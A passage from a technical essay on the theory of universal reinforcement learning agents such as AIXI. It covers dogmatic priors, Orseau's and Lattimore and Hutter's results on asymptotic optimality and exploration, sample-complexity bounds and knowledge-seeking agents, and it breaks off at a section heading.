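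1. The mixture includes $\mu$ with weight $w(\mu)$, so it gives every event at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. If $w(\mu)=0.001$, an event with true probability 0.5 has a mixture probability of at least 0.0005. The agent never rules out anything that can happen.
2. Under this condition, the agent's predictions merge with the truth. Compare the probabilities that $\xi$ and $\mu$ give to any event in the future, however distant. The largest difference between them tends to zero with probability 1.
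3. A value is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1, so the two values can differ by no more than the two sets of predictions do.

The same policy $\pi$ appears on both sides of the formula, and the predictions in step 2 are about futures in which the agent keeps following $\pi$. If $\pi$ is the Bayes-optimal policy, the agent ends up with a correct estimate of the reward it will get. The theorem does not involve the best achievable value $V^*_\mu$.

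The earlier agent that always takes the safe action assigns a weight of only 0.01 to the environment where the untried action gives a reward of 1. It expects 0.6 per step and receives 0.6, so the theorem holds from the start. It also expects that switching permanently to the untried action would give an average reward of 0.01 per step. If the true average is 1, this estimate is off by 0.99 at the first step and remains so after a million steps.

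Something similar happens when several agents learn about one another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies Bayesian agents whose hypotheses include the truth about the whole situation, including the agents themselves. Their predictions converge to the truth, but each agent is only guaranteed to come close to a best response to its own beliefs.

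### When the trial could be a trap

In the example with the safe action, a patient enough agent would explore, because a failed trial took only one step and a long enough future could always make up for it. In a modified example, the untried action, if bad, gives 0 forever and the safe action is no longer available.

If the agent gives the good environment a weight of 0.3 and the bad one 0.7, and has $m$ steps to live, it earns $0.3m$ on average by trying the action and $0.6m$ by playing safe. With discounting, the scaled values are 0.3 and 0.6 at any discount rate. Extending the horizon no longer makes the action worth trying, because the damage from a failed trial lasts as long as the benefit from a successful one. The agent would try the action only if it gave the good environment a weight above 0.6.

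Suppose the action is in fact good. The agent still learns nothing about it from safe steps, so it never tries the action. The value gap is 0.4 at every step, which violates all three forms of asymptotic optimality.

### Hutter's conjecture and Orseau's refutation

The trap might explain this failure. AIXI considers every computable environment, and planning over beliefs may lead to enough exploration in most of them. Lattimore and Hutter recount that Hutter had conjectured the stronger claim that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments.

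Laurent Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) disproved the conjecture for AIXI, and extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any static prior. A static prior is one that the designer fixes in advance and that changes only through Bayes' rule. Lattimore and Hutter call the result somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents explore in a principled way.

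A Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring even when the environment has no permanent trap. In Leike's example, the agent starts in a room where it can stay or leave. Staying gives a reward of ½ at each step. Leaving takes the agent into a corridor with no reward, which eventually leads back to the room. If the agent leaves at step $t$, the corridor lasts $H_t(1/t)$ steps, after which only a fraction $1/t$ of the discount weight remaining at step $t$ is left. With a discount factor of 0.99, the corridor lasts 688 steps if the agent leaves at step 1,000 and 1,375 steps if it leaves at step 1,000,000. The best policy in this environment, $\mu$, is to stay forever.

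Suppose that the Bayes-optimal agent, acting in $\mu$, left the room infinitely often. This leads to a contradiction:

- Each time it leaves, its true value is at most $1/t$, because the corridor uses up nearly all the discount weight. These values tend to zero as $t$ grows.
- By on-policy convergence, the value the agent itself expects at those moments must also tend to zero.
- But the agent could plan to stay forever instead. The environment $\mu$ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is at least the original $w(\mu)$. Staying earns ½ in $\mu$, so the agent's best plan is always worth at least $w(\mu)/2$.

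The value the agent expects can't tend to zero while staying above $w(\mu)/2$. So after some step $t_0$, the agent never leaves the room.

Now take a second environment $\nu$ that is identical to $\mu$ except that after step $t_0$, leaving always gives a reward of 1. The agent's experience in $\nu$ is the same as in $\mu$, so it still stays. After $t_0$ it receives ½ at every step while the best policy receives 1, so even the running average of the gap does not converge to zero. $\nu$ is computable because a program for it needs only the program for $\mu$ and the number $t_0$.

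AIXI gives some weight to $\nu$ from the beginning, and to similar environments for every other possible switching time, but this doesn't keep it exploring. A smaller class of environments shows why. Suppose the agent gives $\mu$ a weight of 0.1 and divides the other 0.9 among environments in which leaving becomes better than staying at step 1, step 2, step 3 and so on. At a late step, leaving loses almost ½ in $\mu$ and gains at most ½ in an environment where it is already better. The agent should therefore leave only if the environments where leaving is already better have, in total, about as much weight as $\mu$ or more. If it leaves and finds the empty corridor, it rules out all those environments. Bayes' rule doesn't change the relative weights of the deterministic environments that remain, so each failed late attempt removes at least about 0.1 of the original 0.9. After about nine late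 attempts at most, too little weight remains to justify another.

An agent that gives $\mu$ less weight can explore more often, but still only a finite number of times. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

Weak asymptotic optimality would allow the agent to keep exploring. With geometric discounting, trips down the corridor at steps 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and so on would take up a vanishing share of its lifetime. But at the start of each trip, the agent's discounting puts nearly all the weight on the steps it will spend in the corridor.

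Orseau's later paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), assumes that a program can compute how far ahead the agent looks at each age. Leike's version shows why such a condition matters. The length of the corridor depends on the horizon, so if no program could compute the horizon, $\mu$ might not belong to the class of computable environments. The usual discount functions all meet the condition.

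### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's theorem establishes that the agent eventually stops exploring, but not how much it explores first or how badly it does afterwards. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that with some priors, the agent may not explore at all and may do about as badly as any agent can. Its main example is called the dogmatic prior.

Leike's thesis starts with any computable deterministic policy $\pi$, however bad, and builds the prior one environment at a time. For each environment $\nu$, it defines a second environment $\rho_\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\nu$ as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. From the agent's first departure from $\pi$ onward, $\rho_\nu$ always gives reward 0. A program can simulate $\rho_\nu$ by simulating both $\nu$ and $\pi$, so $\rho_\nu$ is already in AIXI's class of environments.

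Then shift most of the weight to the twins. Take a small number $\varepsilon$, keep a share $\varepsilon$ of the original prior, and give the other $1-\varepsilon$ to the twins in proportion to the weights of their originals:

$$\xi'=\varepsilon\,\xi+(1-\varepsilon)\,\rho,\qquad \rho=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\rho_\nu.$$

Every environment still has positive weight, so this is a legitimate prior for AIXI.

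While the agent follows $\pi$, each twin assigns every percept the same probability as its original does. The agent can still learn a great deal, for example that it is in a maze rather than a card game. But evidence that raises the weight of the maze raises the weight of its punishing twin by the same factor, so the two shares in the formula stay at $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ forever.

The punishing environment's imitation has to be exact. In a simpler example, the environment pays a fixed small reward for obedience. A commenter on the forum post *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* objects that the agent would soon notice it wasn't receiving that reward and would discard the threat. The commenter suggests that the punishing environment instead copy the rewards and inputs of the standard prior for as long as the agent obeys.

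Now compare the two choices after a history $h$ in which the agent has always followed $\pi$. Let $\alpha$ be the action $\pi$ takes next and $\beta$ any other action. Obeying is worth at least what $\pi$ earns, which is the same under $\xi$ and $\rho$. Departing is worth nothing in any of the twins. So

$$V^*_{\xi'}(h\alpha)\ge V^\pi_\xi(h),\qquad V^*_{\xi'}(h\beta)\le\varepsilon\cdot1+(1-\varepsilon)\cdot0=\varepsilon.$$

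Whenever $V^\pi_\xi(h)>\varepsilon$, the action $\alpha$ is therefore the only optimal one.

Let $\varepsilon=0.1$, and let $\pi$ always pull the left of two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.2 at each step and the right lever gives 1. Even if the original mixture $\xi$ assigns probability 1 to these rewards, under the dogmatic prior the left lever is worth 0.2 and the right lever is worth only $0.1\cdot1+0.9\cdot0=0.1$. The agent therefore pulls the left lever forever, correctly predicting each reward but receiving 0.8 less than it could at every step. If it pulled the right lever once and received anything above 0, it would discard all the twins and return to its original beliefs. It never does, because its plan already accounts for that outcome and gives it a probability of only 0.1.

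Leike and Hutter's 2015 proof is shorter and uses a single twin $\rho$ for the whole mixture $\xi$, with $\xi'=\tfrac12\rho+\tfrac\varepsilon2\xi$. The proof allows the weights to add up to less than 1. While the agent follows $\pi$, the twin's posterior weight stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, and the value of departing from $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the weight is about 0.909 and the bound is about 0.091.

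The agent deviates from $\pi$ only when it expects almost no reward from following it. Leike and Hutter illustrate this with an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets every third bit right earns ⅓ on average, so a dogmatic agent keeps following it and does worse than random guessing, which would earn ½. An agent with a horizon of one step deviates when it knows that $\pi$ is about to guess wrong, because it expects no reward from following $\pi$ at that step and ignores any later reward it could lose.

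How strange does a prior have to be to do this? One measure is the number of extra bits that the new universal machine needs to run programs written for the original machine. Leike and Hutter find that it is at most $-\log_2\varepsilon$, rounded up:

| $\varepsilon$ | The agent keeps to $\pi$ if it expects more than | Extra bits for an ordinary program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 7 |
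| 0.001 | 0.001 | 10 |

When Solomonoff's method passively predicts a computable sequence of bits that involves no chance, the number of mistakes is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program for the sequence, so making that program four bits longer allows only a few more mistakes. The predictor corrects its beliefs after those mistakes, but a dogmatic agent never takes the action that would correct its beliefs, so the same four bits can make it lose most of its reward for as long as it runs. Such bounds limit how much the choice of machine can harm prediction, and Leike and Hutter conclude that no theorem can do the same for AIXI.

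If the agent has a finite lifetime, there are only finitely many histories, so one can choose $\varepsilon$ below the smallest value that $\pi$ ever has. Any policy is then the unique Bayes-optimal policy along its own histories for some prior. With an infinite lifetime, one can make AIXI imitate any computable policy long enough that their total values differ by as little as one likes in every environment.

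The choice of prior also affects a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a simplicity prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. If it uses a dogmatic prior, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Some choices of the measure's prior give almost the highest possible score to an agent that does nothing.

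### The indifference prior and Pareto optimality

A different prior makes AIXI indifferent between all policies if it has two actions and a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that reads $m$ extra bits at the start of each program, one for each step. Each bit determines whether the agent's action at that step is swapped for the other one. All strings of extra bits have equal weight, so the agent believes that each action has a 50% chance of being swapped, regardless of past swaps. Every policy is then optimal, and what the agent does depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural, since all its programs are longer than $m$ bits and a longer lifetime would require a different machine.

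*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal under every prior, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. A policy that did would have a higher average value than AIXI under the agent's weights, but AIXI already has the highest because it is Bayes-optimal.

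However, Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose another policy dominates $\pi$. The two must differ, so take a history that both can produce and after which they choose different actions. Some environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The other policy gets less reward there, so it doesn't dominate $\pi$. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because a program for it needs to store only one finite history and one action. An agent that always picks the lever with the lowest known reward is therefore Pareto optimal, as AIXI is.

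Hutter also proved a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy gains more in some environments than it loses in the others when gains and losses are weighted by the agent's own prior. This is equivalent to being Bayes-optimal from the start, so the dogmatic prior argument also applies to it.

### Where Bayes-optimality is enough

Hutter's 2002 paper also contains the best positive result for the Bayes-optimal policy. The paper calls a policy self-optimizing in a class of environments if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class as the lifetime $m$ grows. If any policy is self-optimizing in a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is too.

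To see why, let $\tilde\pi$ be a self-optimizing policy and let $V$ stand for average reward over the whole lifetime. For any environment $\nu$,

$$w(\nu)\big[V^*_\nu-V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\nu\big]\;\le\;\sum_{\rho\in\mathcal M}w(\rho)\big[V^*_\rho-V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\rho\big]\;\le\;\sum_{\rho\in\mathcal M}w(\rho)\big[V^*_\rho-V^{\tilde\pi}_\rho\big].$$

The first step holds because one term of a sum of non-negative numbers can't exceed the sum. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value and so the smallest average shortfall. The right side goes to zero as the lifetime grows, so the left side does too. If $\tilde\pi$ falls short by 0.0001 on average and $\nu$ has a weight of 0.01, the Bayes-optimal policy falls short by at most 0.01 in $\nu$.

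The theorem covers the original example, where a failed trial wastes only one step. The agent makes the trial once its lifetime is long enough, and as the lifetime grows further, the average loss per step from one failed trial approaches zero.

With discounting, a growing effective horizon replaces the growing lifetime. Hutter applies the result to ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, in which the agent can always return to any state. An agent can explore such an environment to any given accuracy in a fixed number of steps. If the effective horizon grows without limit, those steps take up a shrinking fraction of the horizon, and the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.

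If the horizon stays bounded, the guarantee fails even in these environments, where the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike points out that a prior similar to the dogmatic one can then keep the agent from exploring. This already happens in the original example, where an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a weight of 0.01 on the good environment never makes the trial, although nothing irreversible could happen.

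The theorem gives no guarantee for AIXI, because no policy is self-optimizing in AIXI's class of environments. The forum post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory* explains why some classes are unlearnable with an example of two environments. In each, one first move leads irrevocably to heaven and the other to hell, but the moves are swapped between the environments. No policy can do well in both, and AIXI's class contains such pairs.

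Leike adds that the discounted version of the theorem has caused "great confusion" because it is easy to overlook which policy produces the history. If another policy explores, the Bayes-optimal policy can learn enough from the resulting history to act well from then on. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the Bayes-optimal policy would produce such a history. In the trap example, a history of safe steps is consistent with both an environment where the agent should try the untried action and one where it must not. No single continuation is nearly optimal in both, so the theorem doesn't apply however long the history gets.

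### Is stopping a mistake?

In the trap example, trying the unknown action at once meets the strong criterion in both environments. In the good environment, the agent earns 1 per step forever. In the bad one, it ends up in the trap, where the value gap is zero. With weights of 0.3 on the good environment and 0.7 on the bad one, trying the action earns an average of 0.3 per step, while playing safe earns 0.6, although an agent that plays safe in the good environment never learns that it could have earned more. Given those weights, I would choose to play safe.

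Some writers therefore see nothing wrong with AIXI's behaviour. A paper by Cohen and others on the dangers of exploration says AIXI may decide that exploring further isn't worth the risk, and calls this "reasonable behavior". In an online discussion, the commenter Dai asked why the paper, which called for more theory about the "parenting" of artificial agents, didn't conclude that Bayes-optimality is a better standard than asymptotic optimality. The reply was that parenting is compatible with preferring Bayes-optimality, since in the simplest version a parent would help a Bayes-optimal agent.

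The defence is convincing when the agent has good reason to expect harm from exploring. But the dogmatic agent also stays with $\pi$ because it calculates that departing would probably lead to permanent loss. Both agents are Bayes-optimal, because Bayes-optimality is defined relative to the prior. Whether an agent is prudent or dogmatic depends on whether its prior was reasonable, and an agent that never departs from $\pi$ can't settle that from experience.

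This suggests choosing a better prior rather than changing the way the agent plans. With the right beliefs, planning would produce the right amount of exploration, and an extra rule for exploring would only make the agent take risks it has good reason to avoid. But it is hard to say which priors are right. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's (2010) attempt to find a natural universal machine. Müller considered how easily the machines can simulate one another and looked for a stable distribution over them, but none exists. One could also require that the machine and some standard reference machine can simulate each other with short programs. This limits how much bias a designer can hide in the machine, but someone still has to choose the reference machine.

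A better prior can rule out dogmatism, but Orseau's theorem holds for every static prior. A defender of the Bayesian standard can accept this, because the agent fails in an environment it considered unlikely, where leaving the room becomes rewarding only after the agent has given up on it. An agent can do well on average over all environments and still do poorly in a few improbable ones. The disagreement is therefore about which standard to use, since asymptotic optimality requires success in every environment of the class, including those to which the agent gives almost no weight.

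The argument for requiring more than Bayes-optimality is that it is defined by an average over environments, so its value depends on the weights the prior assigns. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of universal machine, and that it has no remaining nontrivial optimality result that is independent of that choice. They argue that a discounting agent has to start exploiting early, when it still knows little and relies on its prior, and that the lack of exploration then preserves the prior's biases. They suggest adding exploration to reduce the problem. Of the criteria they review, only weak asymptotic optimality is achievable, nontrivial and independent of the prior. They doubt that it is a good criterion, partly because the agent known to meet it has to take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward.

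## What exploration can guarantee in the limit

AIXI's failure leaves open whether some other agent could learn to act optimally in every computable environment. In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter answered much of this question for deterministic environments by proving a three-part negative theorem and one positive theorem.

The negative theorem covers the class of all deterministic computable environments and assumes a deterministic policy, meaning that the history determines the next action.

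1. If a program can compute the discount function, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
2. No computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.
3. With discount weights $\gamma_t=1/(t(t+1))$, no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, whether computable or not.

Each proof starts with an environment in which the policy can do well only by mostly avoiding some action. The proof then constructs a second environment that responds identically to everything the policy does, but gives a high reward for something the policy never does. The policy performs badly in the second environment, and none of its percepts reveal this.

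### Long runs of "down"

For part 1, suppose there are two actions, "up" and "down", and the agent observes only its reward. In the first environment, $\mu$, "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" always gives 0. The best policy is to play "up" forever, which has value ½.

Suppose that $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal, so its value in $\mu$ approaches ½. Consider a run of "down" long enough to use up a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, this takes 29 steps. At the start of such a run, the value of $\pi$ in $\mu$ is at most

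$$\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac14\right)=\tfrac38,$$

which is at least 1/8 below the best value. This can happen only finitely often, so there is a step $T$ after which $\pi$ never makes such a run again.

The second environment, $\nu$, is the same as $\mu$ until step $T$. After that, "up" still gives ½ and "down" still gives 0 until the agent completes one full run of "down". From the last step of that run onward, "down" gives 1.

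In $\nu$, $\pi$ receives the same rewards as in $\mu$, so it acts the same way and never completes a run. Its value is at most ½. A policy that plays "down" from now on gives up at most a quarter of the discount weight and receives 1 on the rest, so its value is at least ¾. At every step after $T$,

$$V^*_\nu-V^\pi_\nu\ \ge\ \tfrac34-\tfrac12=\tfrac14.$$

This contradicts the assumption that $\pi$ is strongly optimal in every environment of the class.

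A program for $\nu$ needs only the number $T$ and a rule for how long a run must be. The rule depends on the discount function, so part 1 requires that function to be computable. Lattimore and Hutter think strongly optimal policies probably exist for some incomputable discount functions, but they expect those functions to be unrealistic.

Neither environment contains a trap. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent in $\nu$ can always unlock a reward of 1 within 29 steps. It misses the reward because it had to stop making long experiments to be strongly optimal in $\mu$.

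Deterministic policies still fail if a small permanent gap is allowed. *A Model-Free Universal AI* requires only that the gap stay within some $\varepsilon$ in the limit, and notes that no deterministic policy achieves this for any $\varepsilon$ below ¼. The room and corridor example from the previous section rules out every $\varepsilon$ below ½. A deterministic policy that keeps leaving the room has a gap of almost ½ each time it leaves, and one that stops leaving has a permanent gap of ½ if leaving later becomes rewarding.

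### Why it matters that the policy is deterministic

According to the summary of the 2011 paper, no agent can satisfy the strong version, but the proof covers only deterministic policies. When a deterministic policy is about to start a long run of "down", the run is certain, so the full loss from it is subtracted from the policy's value at that step. A stochastic policy that starts the run with probability 1/1,000 loses only about a thousandth as much value.

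According to Cohen and colleagues, the main advantage of stochastic policies is that the probability of exploring can go to zero while the agent still explores infinitely often, as it does when it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. Their agent, described in the next section, uses this to achieve strong asymptotic optimality when its horizon is bounded.

### Environments that compute the policy

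Part 2 has a shorter proof. Given any computable policy $\pi$, define an environment that gives reward 0 when the agent takes the action $\pi$ would take, and 1 otherwise. This environment is computable because a program can run $\pi$ on the history and compare its action with the agent's. The best value is always 1 and the value of $\pi$ is always 0, so the average gap is 1, the largest possible.

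If $\pi$ is incomputable, this environment is generally incomputable too, and so lies outside the class. The argument therefore applies to any deterministic program but may not apply to an incomputable policy. It also might not apply to a program that uses random numbers, because the environment can run a copy of the program but can't predict the numbers it will draw. Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether such a program can be weakly optimal, though they think it unlikely.

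### How the discount function decides the matter

In part 3, the agent becomes more far-sighted as it ages. With discount weights $1/(t(t+1))$, the total weight remaining at step $t$ is $\Gamma_t=1/t$. Half of it falls on steps $t$ to $2t-1$, so an experiment that uses half of the remaining weight lasts about as long as the agent has already lived.

In the first environment, "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives ¼. If the policy plays "down" from step $t$ through step $2t$, its value is more than 1/16 below the best during the first half of that run. That half makes up a quarter of all steps up to $2t$, so the average gap over those steps is more than 1/64. A weakly optimal policy can do this only finitely often.

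In the second environment, "down" starts to give 1 once the agent has made such a run after some late step $T$. The policy never does, so its value is at most ½. Playing "down" from step $t$ onward gives ¼ on about half of the discount weight and 1 on the other half:

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac12\cdot 1=\tfrac58.$$

The policy therefore ends up about 1/8 short at every step, and the average gap does not go to zero either.

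Geometric discounting avoids this problem because the same kind of experiment takes up a shrinking share of the agent's lifetime:

| Agent's age | Steps carrying half the remaining weight, $\gamma=0.99$ | Same, weights $1/(t(t+1))$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 (69% of its age) | 100 (100%) |
| 10,000 | 69 (0.7%) | 10,000 (100%) |
| 1,000,000 | 69 (0.007%) | 1,000,000 (100%) |

In 2013, Lattimore proved more generally that, in this class, a deterministic policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal only if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, that is, $H_t(\varepsilon)/t\to 0$ for every $\varepsilon$.

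This complicates the case for a growing horizon, which the Bayes-optimal policy needs for its guarantee in recoverable Markov decision processes. If the horizon grows in proportion to age, no deterministic policy achieves even the weak form across all deterministic computable environments. A horizon that grows without limit but more slowly than age, such as one proportional to $\sqrt t$, meets both conditions.

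One could also drop discounting and consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, as Legg and Hutter suggested in 2007. Lattimore and Hutter observe that all their negative results still hold under this change, but their positive theorem does not. They call choosing a discount function a major philosophical challenge.

### A policy that explores in bursts

The positive theorem uses geometric discounting. Put all the deterministic computable environments in a list $\mu_1,\mu_2,\mu_3,\dots$ The agent then acts by two rules:

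- Normally, it takes the best action for the first environment on the list that agrees with its whole history.
- At each step $t$, it starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/t$. The burst lasts about $\log t$ steps, during which the agent chooses every action at random.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, this policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment. The proof has three steps.

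First, the agent's model eventually stops changing. The agent never returns to an environment that the history has contradicted, so it only moves down the list. It can't move past the true environment, because the history never contradicts that one. The agent therefore settles on a final model, which may not be the true environment but agrees with everything the agent will ever see.

Second, the best policy for the final model also does well on average in the true environment. If it didn't, steps with a sizeable gap would be common enough for infinitely many bursts to start at them. At any such step, following the truly best policy for one effective horizon would produce a percept that contradicts the model. Otherwise, the model would predict the same higher rewards, and planning with it would do about as well. Each burst has a small but fixed probability of choosing exactly those actions,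 so with probability 1 at least one of the infinitely many bursts would contradict the model. This is impossible because the model is final.

Third, the share of time the agent spends in bursts goes to zero, and so does the average loss from exploring. With natural logarithms, the agent starts about 14 bursts in its first million steps, none longer than about 14 steps, and explores for roughly 100 steps in total.

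The bursts have to get longer because no fixed length is enough for every environment. If each burst lasted 10 steps, the agent in the first "up" and "down" environment would eventually stop making runs of 11 "downs". It would then fail in a second environment that rewards such a run. With geometric discounting, the burst length needed for any given accuracy stays constant as the agent ages, so bursts of $\log t$ steps eventually exceed it. Lattimore and Hutter expect the theorem to extend to horizons that grow no faster than $\log t$.

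Bursts also have to become rarer, or exploring would keep lowering the average value, but they must not become rare too quickly. If a burst started at time $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, the expected number of bursts over the agent's infinite life would be less than two, and with probability 1 the agent would eventually stop exploring.

The random timing also matters. If the agent followed a computable timetable, some environment could reward a run of "down" only at times when the timetable never schedules one. A deterministic version of the policy exists, but it requires a fixed sequence of choices that is random in a strict mathematical sense, and no program can generate such a sequence.

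Another reason the policy is incomputable is that no program can list all and only the computable environments, so none can search that list for the first one that fits. The proof also covers only deterministic environments. A stochastic environment can give positive probability to almost any history, so a bad model may never be contradicted outright.

Lattimore and Hutter say that if the list put simpler environments first, their policy would probably behave much like AIXI, except that it never stops exploring. They believe that adding similar exploration to AIXI would make it weakly optimal, but leave the proof open.

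### The authors' replies to the negative results

Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that part 2 looks like a problem for building general agents, since nobody can build an incomputable policy, but they give several reasons why it may be less serious than it appears.

One is that a program with true random numbers could succeed, although they doubt it. They also point out that the environment in part 2 is about as complex as the policy it defeats, and that the world doesn't generally seem to be designed against the agent. This is less reassuring if the environment contains other learning agents, because each side could keep growing more complex to outdo the other.

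The point about complexity doesn't help with part 1, because the environment there needs only a rule for measuring runs and the step $T$, not a simulation of the policy. Writing down $T$ takes about 20 bits if $T$ is around a million.

A smaller class of environments may also be enough. If a program can list the class and every environment in it is computable, a program with access to random numbers can carry out the burst policy. One such class is the set of finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

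They also suggest accepting that weak optimality is too demanding and looking for a weaker criterion that is still useful. Their definition of weak optimality is already lenient, since a stricter one could require the number of serious mistakes in $n$ steps to grow more slowly than $\log n$.

They say that limits are mathematically convenient but that in practice people usually care about how an agent behaves sooner. This makes the negative results less worrying, but it limits the practical value of the positive theorem just as much.

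### How long the limit can take

The second step of the positive proof requires only that each burst has some fixed chance of success. With numbers put in, that chance is tiny. Let the discount factor be 0.9 and the average gap be $\varepsilon=0.1$. The proof considers the horizon at $\varepsilon/4$:

$$H(0.025)=\left\lceil\frac{\log 0.025}{\log 0.9}\right\rceil=36.$$

The count includes the steps at both ends, so 37 random actions in a row have to match the best policy. With two possible actions, this happens with probability $2^{-37}$, or in about one in 137 billion bursts. The agent starts only about 21 bursts in its first billion steps, and no burst is 36 steps long until about step $4\times10^{15}$.

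These figures exaggerate the wait, because the proof counts only the first 37 actions of each burst and assumes that they all matter. For a fairer estimate, suppose a lock gives no reward until the agent enters a particular sequence of 21 "ups" and "downs", and then gives 1 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the code is worth $0.9^{21}\approx0.11$, so an agent that never tries it has a gap of that size at every step.

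Let the first environment on the agent's list be one where the reward is always 0. This fits the history until the lock opens, so the agent has no reason to prefer any action. Suppose it plays "up" outside its bursts, and the code begins and ends with "down", so that the whole code has to come up within a burst. This takes about $2^{21}$, or 2.1 million, random actions. By step $n$, the agent has taken about $(\ln n)^2/2$ of them, so the lock typically opens when

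$$\frac{(\ln n)^2}{2}\approx2^{21},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \ln n\approx 2048,\quad n\approx10^{889}.$$

The policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in this environment, but for any practical purpose it never opens the lock.

An agent that knew its environment was one of these locks could try all the codes in about 44 million steps. Because it would know that the class is finite, it could explore intensively at first and then stop. Knowing such limits in advance makes guarantees about speed possible. For finite classes of deterministic environments, *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) bounds the number of steps at which an agent falls short of the best value by more than a given amount.

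In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) prove a similar bound for finite classes of stochastic environments. Their algorithm keeps a set of plausible environments and looks for the policy whose value differs most between two of them. If the difference is large, it follows that policy for about one effective horizon and compares the reward with both predictions. Otherwise, it follows the best policy for one of the remaining environments. It discards an environment when the accumulated rewards differ too much from its predictions. Comparing rewards lets the algorithm learn even though no history ever recurs.

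With $N$ environments and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all but about

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}\,\log^2\frac{N}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

steps, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The proof's constants are very large. For just two environments, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, they allow more than a trillion bad steps. The formula is more useful for showing how the difficulty grows, which is roughly in proportion to the number of environments.

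No algorithm can avoid this growth in general. Lattimore and colleagues give a class of environments with $N$ actions in which a different action is slightly better in each environment, and learning which one takes a number of steps proportional to $N$. Many classes have more structure, such as finite Markov decision processes, where an observation about one state helps to judge many candidate environments at once. Specialised algorithms therefore learn much faster there than the rate in the general bound.

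The result extends to an infinite class if finitely many groups of similar environments cover it. Two environments are similar if every policy has nearly the same value in both after every history. The class of all computable environments can't be covered this way, and Lattimore and colleagues state that no agent has a finite bound that holds for the whole class.

Any deterministic policy has infinitely many bad steps in one of the two "up" and "down" environments. If it keeps making long runs of "down", its value is at least 1/8 below optimal infinitely often in the first environment. If it eventually stops making them, its value is at least 1/4 below optimal at every later step in the second.

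## Exploring in order to gain information

The burst policy picks its exploratory actions at random, so it takes a long time to open a lock with a 21-step code. A Bayesian agent can do better by using its weights to identify actions whose results it can't yet predict. It can then plan experiments with the same method it uses to plan for reward.

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) introduced an agent whose only goal is to gain information by exploring its world as well as possible. It receives no external reward, so it needs no teacher to supply one. Orseau places it halfway between Solomonoff induction, which only predicts, and AIXI. Rewarding an agent for information is an older idea, which *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) traces to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995.

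### Two measures of knowledge

A knowledge-seeking agent plans with the same expectimax as AIXI. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), the only difference is that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function is a measure of knowledge instead of the reward.

The measures use entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1,p_2,\dots$, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i\log_2p_i$. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

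Orseau's entropy-seeking agent looks for percepts that its own mixture finds hard to predict. If it plans up to step $m$, the value of a policy is

$$V^{\pi,m}_{\text{Ent}}(h_{<t})=\mathbb E^\pi_\xi\big[-\log_2\xi(e_{t:m}\mid h_{<t}\,\|\,a_{t:m})\big].$$

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced this with an information-seeking value:

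$$V^{\pi,m}_{\text{IG}}(h_{<t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,\mathrm{KL}_m(\nu^\pi,\xi^\pi\mid h_{<t}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}_m$ measures how much the predictions of environment $\nu$ differ from those of the mixture, up to step $m$, if the agent follows $\pi$. It is zero only if the predictions are the same. A policy therefore scores well if the environments the agent still believes in make different predictions. The policy's score equals the information gain, which is the expected drop in the entropy of the agent's weights.

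### Why noise distracts one agent and not the other

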